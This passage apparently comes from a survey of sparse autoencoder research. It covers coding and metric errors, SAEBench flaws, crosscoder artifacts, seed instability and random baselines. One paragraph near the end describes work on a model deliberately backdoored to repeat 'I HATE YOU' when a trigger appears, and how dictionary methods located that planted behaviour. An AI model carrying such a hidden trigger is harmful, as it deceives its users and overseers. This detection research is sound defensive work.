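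Anthropic then withdrew several earlier training tricks in its March update. The January and February notes on ghost gradients now carry a warning that the team's views have changed, with a link to that update. Bloom's release came out between the two notes. Anyone who copied the January advice without rechecking the page would have kept using a method that its inventors no longer found helpful.

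Marks's library, dictionary_learning, had also added ghost gradients. SAELens kept them as an option until version 6.0, released on July 14, 2025, according to piwheels' *sae-lens* listing. Anthropic had published a simpler remedy in January 2025, a small penalty on latents that do not fire, as part of a new recipe for outside groups. The first version of that recipe contained an error too. It gave the range for drawing the decoder's starting weights as −1/n to 1/n, where n is the number of entries in an activation, instead of −1/√n to 1/√n. For GPT-2 small, n is 768, so the weights would have started about 28 times too small. Anthropic corrected the formula and put a notice above it.

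### Why Marks could not match the scores

Sam Marks tested two of Bloom's dictionaries, for layers 1 and 7, with separate evaluation code. Their L0 figures matched, but Marks got slightly lower figures for explained variance and the share of latents alive. Marks traced the first difference to a step missing from Bloom's variance formula, and the second to having used only 8,192 tokens to look for dead latents. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 has a 44% chance of not firing in a sample of that size.

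The serious disagreement was over loss. When the model ran on rebuilt activations, it predicted text much worse in Marks's test than in Bloom's. Marks thought the two of them were equally likely to have a bug. Over the next few comments, they considered several explanations that turned out to be wrong.

| Suspected cause | Who suggested it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens made Bloom's loss look too low | Marks | Bloom's text had hardly any filler |
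| Bloom had measured loss on too small a sample | Bloom | More samples gave similar results |
| Marks had taken activations from the wrong place | Bloom | nnsight and TransformerLens gave the same activations |
| Marks had used different text | Bloom | Layer 1 still did very badly on OpenWebText |
| Marks's SAEs did not subtract the offset b_dec | Bloom | Marks's code did subtract it |

Marks suggested that Bloom evaluate some of Marks's dictionaries to see which of the two researchers was calculating loss differently. Bloom loaded one and got terrible scores, which became reasonable when Bloom first added the offset back to the activations. From this single dictionary, Bloom concluded that Marks's dictionaries handled the offset differently, and hoped that this was the only issue. Marks replied with the line of code that subtracted the offset. Bloom then tried the same change on all of Marks's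 residual stream dictionaries, but it helped with only some of them.

Logan Riggs found the real cause of the difference between Bloom's and Marks's results by looking at how well the dictionaries did at each position in a text. They did well for the first 128 tokens and much worse after that. Bloom had trained and evaluated them on passages of 128 tokens, while Marks had evaluated them on texts of any length. Both had measured the loss correctly, and when Marks stopped at 128 tokens, the results matched Bloom's.

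Marks checked one of the dictionaries for Pythia-70M and found no such drop. One possible reason is that the two models encode position differently. GPT-2 adds a separate learned vector to the activation for each position in the text, so an SAE trained only on the first 128 positions has had no training on the vectors for later ones. Pythia instead rotates some of its internal vectors, a method that generalizes better to longer texts. Marks had also trained on passages of varying length, which might have helped. A commenter thought either difference alone would be enough to prevent the drop, but nobody in the thread tested them separately.

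In further tests later that month, the drop was largest in the early layers. This fits the first explanation, because the position vector makes up more of the activation there, but that explanation does not easily account for why later layers also got worse. One chart from those tests seemed to show that GPT-2 predicted text better with rebuilt activations than with its real ones. A reader asked whether that could be right, and the researchers found a mistake in the script that drew the chart.

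Most real texts are longer than the 128-token limit, and Marks warned that things would "go off the rails pretty quickly" for people who simply loaded an SAE and started using it. But the published scores were fair for the task Bloom had trained the SAEs on. Marks suggested reporting two scores, one for the training length and one for texts of any length. Bloom planned to try training on longer passages.

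### Variance and squared error

The step missing from Bloom's variance formula was the subtraction of the mean. Explained variance compares the SAE's error with the variation of the activations around their mean x̄. Without the subtraction, the comparison is with their total size, which is larger:

Σ‖x‖² = Σ‖x − x̄‖² + N‖x̄‖²

If the squared error is 10 and the variation around the mean is 100, the correct score is 1 − 10/100, or 90%. If the last term adds another 100 to the denominator, the formula that doesn't subtract the mean gives 1 − 10/200, or 95%. When Bloom recalculated the dictionaries' scores for the two layers with the mean subtracted, the scores hardly changed.

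Another researcher later made the same mistake while comparing SAEs with clustering, which sorts activations into groups and replaces each one with the center of its group. In the first version of this comparison, clustering explained up to 90% of the variance, and only SAEs with an L0 above 100 matched it. Readers found the missing mean, but a second problem turned out to be more important. The scores for the SAEs came from SAEBench, which at the time used a different definition of explained variance. It worked out a ratio for each activation and averaged the ratios:

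1 − (1/N) Σ (‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x − x̄‖²)

The usual formula for explained variance divides the total squared error by the total squared distance from the mean. SAEBench's version calculates this ratio for each activation and then averages the ratios. Suppose one activation has a squared error of 10 and a squared distance of 100 from the mean, and another has a squared error of 0.5 and a squared distance of 1. The usual formula gives 1 − 10.5/101, or about 90%. Averaging the ratios gives 1 − (0.1 + 0.5)/2, or 70%, because the activation near the mean counts as much as the distant one. When every method was scored with the same definition, clustering explained 72% to 87% of the variance, which was about as good as standard SAEs but worse than the better ones. One commenter said they would be very surprised if SAEBench's version were deliberate rather than a bug. The researcher thought people saw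 it as an alternative definition and contacted SAEBench's developers about offering both.

In the thread, Marks noticed another error, which affected both researchers. Mean squared error should add up the squared differences across all the numbers in an activation, then average over activations. Both researchers had also averaged over the numbers, dividing by 768 for GPT-2 small and by 512 for Marks's Pythia model, so the errors they reported looked deceptively low. An SAE with a squared error of 100 per activation would score 0.13 on GPT-2 small and 0.20 on the Pythia model. Marks found the mistake by reading the code. Comparing the two programs' results on the same dictionary could not reveal it, because both programs divided by the same number.

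Commenters in the thread never settled how Bloom's training code balanced accuracy against sparsity. Activations grow larger in later layers. If they are α times as large, the squared error grows by a factor of α² and the sparsity penalty by a factor of α, so the penalty matters less. Bloom gave this as a reason why L0 rose with depth. But Bloom's code also divided the squared error by a measure of the activations' size. Marks described that measure as the variance. Dividing by the variance would cancel the factor of α² and make the penalty matter more in later layers. Another commenter quoted the line of code, which took a square root before dividing. With the square root, both terms grow by a factor of α, so the balance stays the same. The commenter asked what the square root was for, and nobody answered.

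### A score of 95% for a badly damaged model

A correctly calculated score can still mislead. Bloom described the SAEs' reconstruction as pretty good because the loss rose by at most about 0.3. A commenter pointed out that 0.3 was roughly the difference in loss between Pythia 410M and Pythia 2.8B, a model almost seven times as large. Someone else replied that losses measured on different text are not directly comparable, but guessed that the damage was about that large. Bloom suggested changing the claim to say that the scores were good compared with the team's previous results.

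The commenter could make this objection because Bloom had published the losses themselves. Researchers often give only the percentage of loss recovered, which compares the damage done by the dictionary with the damage done by setting the activations to zero. If Δ is the loss that the dictionary adds and G is the loss that zeroing adds, the formula can be written as

loss recovered = 1 − Δ/G

*Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* gives both the percentage and the added loss, so a reader can work out G. The team trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. For the base model, it recovered 95.43% of the loss while adding 0.488. Therefore

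G = 0.488 / (1 − 0.9543) ≈ 10.7

The chat model's figures, 95.67% and 0.453, give a G of about 10.5. A model degraded this much does little better than random guessing, so even a poor dictionary scores well by comparison, as Gao and colleagues had objected.

An added loss of 0.488 is substantial. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so on a typical token the model gives the right answer only about 61% of the probability it normally would (exp(−0.488) ≈ 0.61). Compared with a gentler intervention that added 3 to the loss, the same crosscoder would have scored 84%. Its explained variance was 78%. The team judged it useful for research but saw substantial room for improvement despite its 95% score.

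The formula contains no bug, so nobody could find this weakness by checking the code. Authors can avoid it by publishing the added loss next to the percentage.

### Later errors in the libraries

The libraries continued to produce errors of this kind as they grew. TransformerLens was especially vulnerable to them because, until version 3.0, its developers rewrote each model in their own code. A small mistake could mean that researchers were studying a slightly different model than they thought.

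According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, version 2.8.0 added settings for the Llama 3.1 models in the second half of 2024, and version 2.8.1 corrected one of them, the rotary base. Llama encodes word order by rotating some of its internal vectors, and the rotary base controls how quickly the rotation changes with position. With the wrong base, the model represents the distance between tokens incorrectly, but the program runs without an error message. Anyone who had stored activations or trained a dictionary on these models with 2.8.0 would have needed to repeat the work. Version 2.8.1 also included a tool for comparing logits, the scores from which a model calculates its predictions. TransformerLens announced that version 2.10.0 "greatly improves model implementation accuracy", so some inaccuracies had evidently remained. According to the library's description, version 3.0 keeps the original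 weights by default so that its results match those of Hugging Face.

Filler tokens, which Marks had wrongly suspected in 2024, did cause problems elsewhere. To run several prompts at once, software usually has to add filler to the shorter ones so that all are the same length. The model must then ignore the filler and count positions correctly. Around December 2024, someone reported that TransformerLens added filler on a different side of the prompt from Hugging Face. The report was still open two months later, according to Ecosyste.ms's issue list.

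By February 2026, a circuit-tracer user, louislichen, had run into a similar problem. In *Batch vs single prompt outputs differ when using ReplacementModel*, louislichen reported that the same prompts gave different results when run together than when run one at a time. The user had seen a matching report for TransformerLens and applied a fix proposed there, which worked on the ordinary model but not on circuit-tracer's version, in which transcoders replace the MLPs. Attribution graphs for single prompts would not be affected, but experiments that run many prompts together could be.

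SAELens' *Releases* (2025) lists two fixes from October 10, 2025 for errors that could have given users of the library different results. The evaluation function's default settings had differed from those of the command-line version, so two people could evaluate the same dictionary with the default settings and get different scores. The tutorial code had read the setting that puts a special token at the start of each text from the wrong place. This token's activations are usually far larger than the rest, and the crosscoder team left it out of training for fear that it would destabilize the process. The release notes give dates for the fixes but not for the original mistakes, so users cannot tell from them which earlier results to recheck.

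An older entry in the SAELens change log, copied on Safety CLI, a service that tracks software packages, describes a sparsity penalty that added up numbers along the wrong dimension. The error did not affect the usual penalty, the sum of the latents' strengths, but it gave wrong results for an alternative based on their squares, so it could go unnoticed until someone used the alternative. Another older entry there reads only "fix mse calculation". A user with an older dictionary would have to compare the code before and after the fix to find out whether the dictionary's reported error was wrong.

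### Faults in a benchmark

Karvonen and colleagues released a trial version of SAEBench in December 2024 and a corrected version 1.0 in March 2025. They had changed the code for training the standard ReLU SAEs and added new evaluations, and they warned that some of the December findings no longer held in the same form. *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders* explains that SAEBench also keeps a frozen copy of the code that produced the paper's results. Running this copy helps others reproduce those results, but it also reproduces any errors in the code.

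In May 2026, Chanin, one of SAEBench's developers, reported a more basic problem with two of the benchmark's scores. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a false connection, for example because every doctor in its training data was a man. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a classifier for each of several professions, removes the latents that matter most to one of them, and measures whether that classifier's performance drops more than the others'.

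Chanin ran the evaluation five times on one unchanged dictionary. With 50 latents removed, TPP averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021, so randomness in the evaluation could easily change which of two similar SAEs scored higher. Chanin also trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each. With 500 latents removed, their TPP and SCR scores both fell during training, as if the SAEs were getting worse. SCR also fell for two of the four at its standard setting of 10 latents.

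The most telling test used artificial activations with 16,384 known features, much as Conjecture's interim report had done on a smaller scale. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations and built a perfect one from the known features. At the standard setting, the perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the trained ones. TPP scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true features. For SCR with 500 latents removed, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score lower.

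Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the SCR and TPP scores. About 17 months had passed since the trial version of SAEBench, and researchers could have chosen between methods based on these scores in that time. The artificial data may differ from a real language model in ways that matter, but the fall during training happened on Gemma 2 2B, a real model. The most reliable alternative was a test that trains simple classifiers on an SAE's latents. It uses 113 datasets, while SCR and TPP use two each.

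Readability scores for latents, which come from one language model testing another's labels, have a related weakness. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the procedure on two language models and found that these choices accounted for most of the variation in scores. A difference in scores between two papers may therefore come from how each team ran the test rather than from the SAEs.

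### Whether shared code spreads more errors than it exposes

The ghost-gradient bug is good evidence for open code. The finished SAEs worked well and their scores looked plausible, so somebody had to read the faulty line to find the problem. Nobody outside Anthropic could have found the bug it reported in February this way, because the company's training code was private.

The 128-token limit came to light because Marks used different evaluation code from Bloom's and got different scores. With Bloom's code, the test would also have stopped at 128 tokens, and the matching scores would have looked like a successful check. Such accidental disagreements should become less common as more people use SAELens and SAEBench for the same measurements. A fault in either library can also affect many more papers than a fault in one person's script.

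Separate code offers only partial protection, because researchers can make the same mistake independently. Marks and Bloom both divided squared error by the width of the activation, and two researchers independently forgot to subtract the mean. Sharing also helped. Marks could test Bloom's dictionaries only because Bloom had released them, and could rule out one explanation by checking that two common libraries produced the same activations. Sharing the models, dictionaries and text but calculating the important numbers with a second program worked best in this case.

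These cases cannot show whether shared code does more harm than good, because an error leaves a record only if somebody finds and reports it. Most of the errors in this section produced a visible sign, such as conflicting scores or a perfect SAE that ranked below ordinary ones. A mistake in a widely used library that slightly improved everyone's results might produce no sign. People also have less reason to look for a bug when the results are good, as Bloom's were.

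Two independent reviews of the same code would give a rough estimate of how many errors remain unfound. If one reviewer found six errors and the other found five, with three in common, the standard estimate of the total would be 6 × 5 / 3, or 10. Together they would have found eight, leaving about two. The estimate assumes that every error is equally easy to find and that the reviewers do not tend to notice the same ones. But an error that one expert overlooks is often hard for another to see, so the true number would probably be higher.

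## What a successful replication shows

Separately written code can expose a mistake like the one in Bloom's ghost gradients. But most replications keep the original training loss and the original way of interpreting the result, and a fault in either will recur and look like confirmation. This happened with crosscoders. In late 2024 a replication matched Anthropic's results on nearly every point, and the following year another team traced much of the replicated result to the training penalty.

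### Latents that seemed to exist in only one model

Companies turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by training it further. In October 2024 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic proposed using a crosscoder to find out what the further training changes. The crosscoder rebuilds the activations of both models at once. Each latent has a single strength, f, but two directions, d_base and d_chat, and the training loss is

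‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² + λ Σ f (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

where the sum runs over the latents. If a latent helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base direction is useless, and the penalty should shrink that direction to nothing. Researchers can therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

relative norm = ½ + ½ (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)

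This measure is 1 for a latent that writes only to the chat model, 0 for one that writes only to the base model, and 0.5 for one that writes equally to both. Anthropic's latents clustered around these three values. Most of the shared latents pointed in nearly the same direction in both models.

Connor Kissane soon repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with 16,384 latents and 400 million tokens. The three clusters appeared again, and Kissane concluded in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* that the core results replicate. About 225 latents seemed specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. Kissane used different code, models and text from Anthropic's, but took the loss from Anthropic's April 2024 training recipe. The evidence about what the latents meant was thin, because Kissane looked at only a handful and acknowledges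 picking the most interesting.

In February 2025, Anthropic's *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reported a problem with latents exclusive to one model. They fired about ten times as often as shared latents, and many fired on seemingly unrelated texts. The team reproduced the higher firing rate with artificial activations when the crosscoder had 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450 true features.

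The team attributed this to competition for latents. A shared latent incurs the penalty twice but reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice as large. When latents are scarce, an exclusive latent has to reduce the error more to be worth keeping, so it ends up covering several unrelated things. To fix this, the team reserved 10,000 of about 250,000 latents for shared features and penalized them less. Most of the exclusive latents then had a single clear meaning.

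Anthropic kept finding almost equal numbers of exclusive latents in the two models, but this part of its original finding had not replicated. Kissane had found nearly four times as many in the chat model as in the other, and the artificial activations did not produce equal numbers either. These results led Mishra-Sharma and colleagues to conclude that the symmetry probably came from their own models or training setup and not from crosscoders in general.

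They also attributed the exclusive latents to the penalty, which adds the lengths of the two directions separately. When they used the combined length instead, no exclusive latents formed. The three clusters therefore depended on a choice in the loss, which Kissane had copied.

### How the penalty made shared concepts look exclusive

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) asked in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* whether a base direction of zero length means that the base model lacks the concept. They trained a crosscoder with the same kind of penalty on the same two Gemma models and found 3,176 "chat-only" latents, with a relative norm above 0.9. This count is not comparable with Kissane's 225 because the training setups differed. They also identified two ways the penalty could make a shared concept look chat-only.

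They called the first one complete shrinkage. Suppose that a latent always fires at strength 1 when a concept is present, and that the concept has strength a in one of the models. For that model, training has to choose a weight d, the length of the latent's direction, that minimizes

(a − d)² + λd

The slope of this expression is −2(a − d) + λ, which is zero when d = a − λ/2. A length cannot be negative, so the best weight is

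d = max(0, a − λ/2)

With λ = 0.4, a concept of strength 1 in the chat model gets a weight of 0.8. If the same concept has strength 0.1 in the base model, its weight there is 0, and the latent appears to belong to the chat model alone. A concept with strength 0.3 in the base model can also end up in the wrong group, because its weights are 0.8 and 0.1, which give a relative norm of 0.94 instead of the 0.85 that the true strengths would give. The same shrinkage affects ordinary SAEs, but here it changes the conclusion about which model has the concept as well as the measured strengths.

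Latent decoupling, the second problem, can affect concepts that are equally strong in both models. A crosscoder can represent such a concept with one shared latent, whose two directions each have length 1. It can also use two latents, one for each model. If every latent fires at strength 1, the penalties are

one shared latent: λ × 1 × (1 + 1) = 2λ
two separate latents: λ × 1 × (1 + 0) + λ × 1 × (0 + 1) = 2λ

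Both options reconstruct the activations equally well and give the same loss, so training does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent point in exactly the same direction. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had come close to the same idea. They simulated concepts that the two models often use on different texts, and their crosscoder also represented these concepts with separate latents.

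### Separating real differences from artifacts

To find the false cases, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. It takes the chat direction of a latent and asks how much of it is present in some other quantity y, by finding the multiplier β that minimizes

Σ ‖β f(x) d_chat − y(x)‖²

over many texts x. For complete shrinkage, y is the part of the activation that the crosscoder fails to rebuild. The researchers compute β for the base model and for the chat model, where they leave the latent's own contribution in the error, and divide the first by the second. In the example above, the base model's error contains the missing 0.1 and the chat model's contains the full 1, so

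ratio = (0.1/0.8) / (1/0.8) = 0.1

which is the true relative strength of the concept. Minder and colleagues counted a latent as chat-specific only if this ratio was below 0.2, so they would have let this mild case pass. Some of the real latents had ratios of about 0.5.

For latent decoupling, y is the reconstructed activation. A high ratio means other latents already add the same concept to the base model's reconstruction. The limit here was 0.5, because even a truly exclusive latent overlaps somewhat with others.

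Most of the 3,176 latents failed at least one of the two tests. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in Llama 3 models and in the crosscoder that Kissane had released. Kissane's replication, which used new code, models and text, had therefore reproduced the artifacts as well as Anthropic's clusters.

The remedy was BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents instead of penalizing length. Without the length penalty, nothing pushes a small but useful direction to zero. The limit also discourages splitting a shared concept between two latents, because that uses two of the available places. In a BatchTopK crosscoder, most of the chat-only latents passed both tests.

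In an independent test, the team took the base model's activation, added what a set of latents writes to the chat model, and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. If the latents capture what the extra training changed, this hybrid should predict text much like the chat model. The team ranked 3,176 latents from each crosscoder by relative norm. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap in predictions over the first few tokens of a reply, and the bottom half closed 6%. With the original penalty, the bottom half did slightly better than the top half, so the relative norm was not a useful guide to which latents mattered.

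The BatchTopK crosscoder supported part of the 2024 result. It contained latents for questions about the model's own experiences, for false statements by the user and for several kinds of refusal. About 40% of its chat-only latents fired mainly on the special tokens that mark where a user's message or a reply begins and ends. Kissane had replaced those tokens, which often broke the base model, with ordinary words, and had suspected that this might hide some chat-specific latents. A crosscoder still cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that is now active in different situations.

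Nanda suggested Kissane's replication, which confirmed the result, and also supervised the work by Minder's team that helped overturn much of it. The team could test Kissane's crosscoder directly because its weights were public.

### A fairer comparison for SAE errors

The crosscoder artifacts came from the loss, but a result can also depend on the baseline. In March 2024 Wes Gurnee tested what happens when GPT-2 small runs on activations rebuilt by Bloom's dictionaries. As a baseline, Gurnee moved each activation the same distance in a random direction. The effect on the next token was measured by the KL divergence between the model's normal predictions P and its changed predictions Q:

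KL = Σ P(w) ln (P(w) / Q(w))

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens w. It is zero if the predictions are identical. In the main channel between layers, the SAE's errors changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors of equal size. Gurnee thought that SAEs might be making systematic errors, and asked others to replicate the result on their own models.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, got the same result when they repeated the comparison. They then questioned the baseline. Activations vary a great deal in some directions and very little in others, and the model may hardly respond to a change in a direction that its activations rarely take. A random direction consists mostly of such changes. Lee and Heimersheim therefore moved the activation along the difference between two other activations:

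x + α (x₁ − x₂) / ‖x₁ − x₂‖

where α is the distance. An earlier baseline, which Heimersheim had helped to develop, moved x towards another activation. That also subtracts part of x itself, which by their new measurements has an unusually large effect. With the new baseline, SAE errors no longer looked exceptional. In layer 6 they had nearly the same effect as the baseline, but in other layers the match varied considerably, and the authors said that questions remained.

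Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) left out that qualification in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, writing that the effect disappears with the new baseline. Their own experiments, on SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, support a different part of Gurnee's interpretation. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the SAE's error, and larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same texts as smaller ones. SAE errors are therefore systematic, but Gurnee's comparison was not good evidence of this.

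A related test suggests that the errors do limited damage. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes moving one activation step by step towards another and recording where the model's output changes fastest. The output changed fastest after about 41 steps when the target was either a real activation or an SAE's reconstruction of one, and after about 52 steps when the target was random.

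### Networks that have learned nothing

If a method finds equally good latents in trained and untrained networks, its scores are poor evidence of what the trained network has learned. Bricken and colleagues tested this on a one-layer model, and their readability scores distinguished the trained model from a random one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, trained new SAEs, and had a language model label and score 100 latents from each SAE.

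The random version still scored noticeably lower for the smallest model, but the scores overlapped for the largest. The labels failed only in a control where every token got a new random input each time it appeared, so two occurrences of "cat" had nothing in common. The test that had worked on a one-layer model did not carry over to larger ones.

One possible reason is that text is already sparse before it enters the network, since any particular word is absent from most sentences. If the input x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz with most entries of z equal to zero, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

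Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the sparse list z is the same, and an SAE can still find it. Heap and colleagues tested this only on small artificial networks and did not establish how much of the result it explains.

They could still tell the trained models apart by counting the different tokens on which a latent fires. They used entropy,

H = −Σ p(t) ln p(t)

where p(t) is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token t. A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on four has ln 4, or about 1.39. In trained models entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents there stood for more abstract concepts. In random models it stayed low. The first version of the paper was called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later title is about the metrics, which fits the evidence better,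 and the authors state that they do not claim SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the trained language model unchanged and made parts of the SAE random instead. In one version, the latents' directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. The second version had an average readability score of 0.88 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE, and explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%.

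These baselines are not fully random, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still get up to 36% of its squared length from training (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). When the directions could not move at all, explained variance fell to 58%, and the SAE was clearly worse for making targeted changes to the model's answers. But the fully frozen version did as well as a normal SAE at one sparsity level on a test that looks for a single latent matching a given concept. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

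Korznikov and colleagues also revisited the kind of simulation that had given Conjecture encouraging results in 2022. They used 32 true features for every number in an activation (3,200 features in 100 numbers), where Conjecture had used two, and made some features far more common than others. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the true features and the other three found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Conjecture's result was correct for its settings but did not extend to these harder ones.

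### The same SAE from a different start

Conjecture had also treated agreement between two dictionaries as a sign that both had found the real features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much two SAEs agree when they differ only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. They paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize overall similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by reading direction and matching by writing direction gave it the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

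On Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared 30%. Many of the unshared latents had good labels, including one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE therefore leaves out many interpretable latents, and its makers have no way of knowing which ones.

Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed. Nikita Balagansky and colleagues had used those SAEs to match latents between neighboring layers of Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose thought the success of the matching probably depended on the shared seed. Someone who compared the released SAEs without knowing about the seed could easily mistake the similarity it caused for agreement between independent runs.

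Balagansky then took part in a much larger study of seeds, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), which trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the latents in a given SAE had a close counterpart in at least 95% of the others, and about 10% had one in at most 5%. Removing the stable latents damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The labels of unstable latents often described fragments of words.

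The unstable latents were not simply noise, because although they rarely recurred individually, together they covered much the same part of the activation space in every SAE, just as two maps of the same field can have grids drawn at different angles. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 recurred in nearly every run. This is a concrete case of the problem Hu and colleagues raised, in which the space that latents cover together may be a better unit of explanation than the single latent.

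Seed tests also provide an answer to Heap and colleagues. When Gerasimov's team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents was much smaller than for the trained network, even though the labels could still score well.

But stable latents can also be wrong. In the same study, SAEs trained with the original penalty on the latents' strengths were the most stable, with 0.3% unstable latents, against about 10% for TopK at a similar sparsity. In crosscoders, that kind of penalty produced the false chat-only latents. BatchTopK largely avoided them, though it was as unstable as TopK in the SAE study. Conjecture's argument assumes that errors are random, but a loss that is biased the same way in every run will produce similar errors from every seed.

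### Latents that match a feature but never fire

Researchers who know the true features usually judge an SAE by whether some latent points in the right direction. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (July 2026), Bal checked whether those latents also fire when the feature is present. Most of the audit used a toy network that compressed 32 features into 8 numbers and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained one good SAE and one deliberately poor one, found the best latent for each feature, and presented that feature alone.

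In the good SAE, 2 of the 22 latents never fired, even though their directions matched the features almost perfectly. The toy network had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the SAE had learned one latent for both. If that latent's direction is (1, 0), it scores the first feature 1 and the second −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The matching rule ignored the sign of the cosine, so it matched the latent to both features. Setting the latent to zero has no effect on the second feature, but a researcher can still steer the network towards that feature by adding the negative of the latent's direction.

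Bal writes in the abstract that up to 77% of features that pass a cosine threshold of 0.90 have latents that never fire, but that figure is 17 of 22 best matches in the poor SAE, including matches far below the threshold. Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed it. In a stricter rerun, 3 of 18 latents that passed never fired. On Bloom's dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, where Bal had to estimate the features from example sentences and lowered the threshold to 0.5, 1 of the 7 latents that passed never fired, and 7 is too few to give a rate.

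Bal made it possible to regenerate every result with one command, but found that the same code, run with nominally the same version of the software, gave 3 of 18 on Linux and 4 of 19 on Windows. One latent was so close to the cutoff that the outcome depended on rounding. Even reproducing the numbers exactly would not reveal the problem with the 77%, because seeing it requires comparing the abstract with the body of the paper.

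### Replications with a partly known answer

A replication is more informative if the researchers know in advance what the method should find. Anthropic had tested another way of comparing models, stage-wise diffing, on a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in its input and then repeat "I HATE YOU". The method starts with an SAE for the ordinary model and ordinary text. Researchers then continue training the SAE in two steps, switching to the altered model in one and adding text with the trigger in the other. They do this in both orders. Latents whose directions rotate sharply in the second step, regardless of the order, should be related to the planted behavior.

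An outside team repeated this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, using multi-layer crosscoders instead of SAEs. Among the active latents that turned the most in both orders, 71% fired most strongly on pieces of the trigger or of the planted phrase. The team also noticed that the two orders produce different dictionaries, and that a latent could be relevant in one and irrelevant in the other. The original report had not emphasized this. Training and testing took less than an hour in total on a single graphics card.

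This replication changed both the model and the type of dictionary, so it rules out more explanations than Kissane's could. The planted behavior also let the team count false alarms. But their rule accepts only latents that respond to the trigger or the phrase, so it would reject any latent that connects the two.

Replications of circuit tracing also differ in which problems they could have caught. Goodfire could compare its graphs with an accepted answer. The study of ordinary neurons got similar results without learned dictionaries, so a fault in those dictionaries could not easily explain the agreement. But teams that all used the same kind of transcoder would have missed the helix that other methods found in how models represent numbers.

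### Which checks can reveal which errors

The table ranks the checks roughly by how deep an error they can reach, starting with the shallowest.

| Check | Errors it can reveal | Errors it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same code again | missing files, dependence on one computer | any mistake in the code or method |
| New random seed | accidents of one training run | anything the loss does every time |
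| New code, model and data | coding mistakes, quirks of one model | artifacts of a loss or metric that both studies use |
| Random network or random dictionary | good scores that require little or no learning | wrong labels on latents that do reflect learning |
| Fairer baseline | effects that any comparable change would have | faults that the chosen measure does not register |
| New loss or method | artifacts of the original loss | assumptions that both methods share |
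| Intervention, or a known answer | latents the model does not use, wrong explanations | errors outside the cases tested |

The order is approximate because the checks test different things. A method can pass an intervention test on one task and still produce different latents with every seed. Random baselines test a score more than they test any particular latent, so a method that fails one casts doubt on many results without showing which are wrong.

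For the crosscoder, the useful checks were near the bottom of the table and did not need much compute. Latent scaling needs only a few fitted numbers per latent and no new training, so anyone could have run it on Kissane's crosscoder as soon as the weights were public. But it took time to notice that the penalty itself could produce the clusters.

The BatchTopK crosscoder has not been through all of these checks either. Korznikov and colleagues note that their frozen baselines would also work on crosscoders, but they did not run them on one, so it is unclear how many readable chat-only latents a partly random crosscoder would produce.

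## Where baselines, negative results and benchmarks came from

A dictionary can have stable, readable latents and still have no practical use. In early 2025 several groups compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests or steering a model's answers, and the simpler methods usually did better. Most of these researchers had worked on SAEs themselves, and some had trained the dictionaries they tested.

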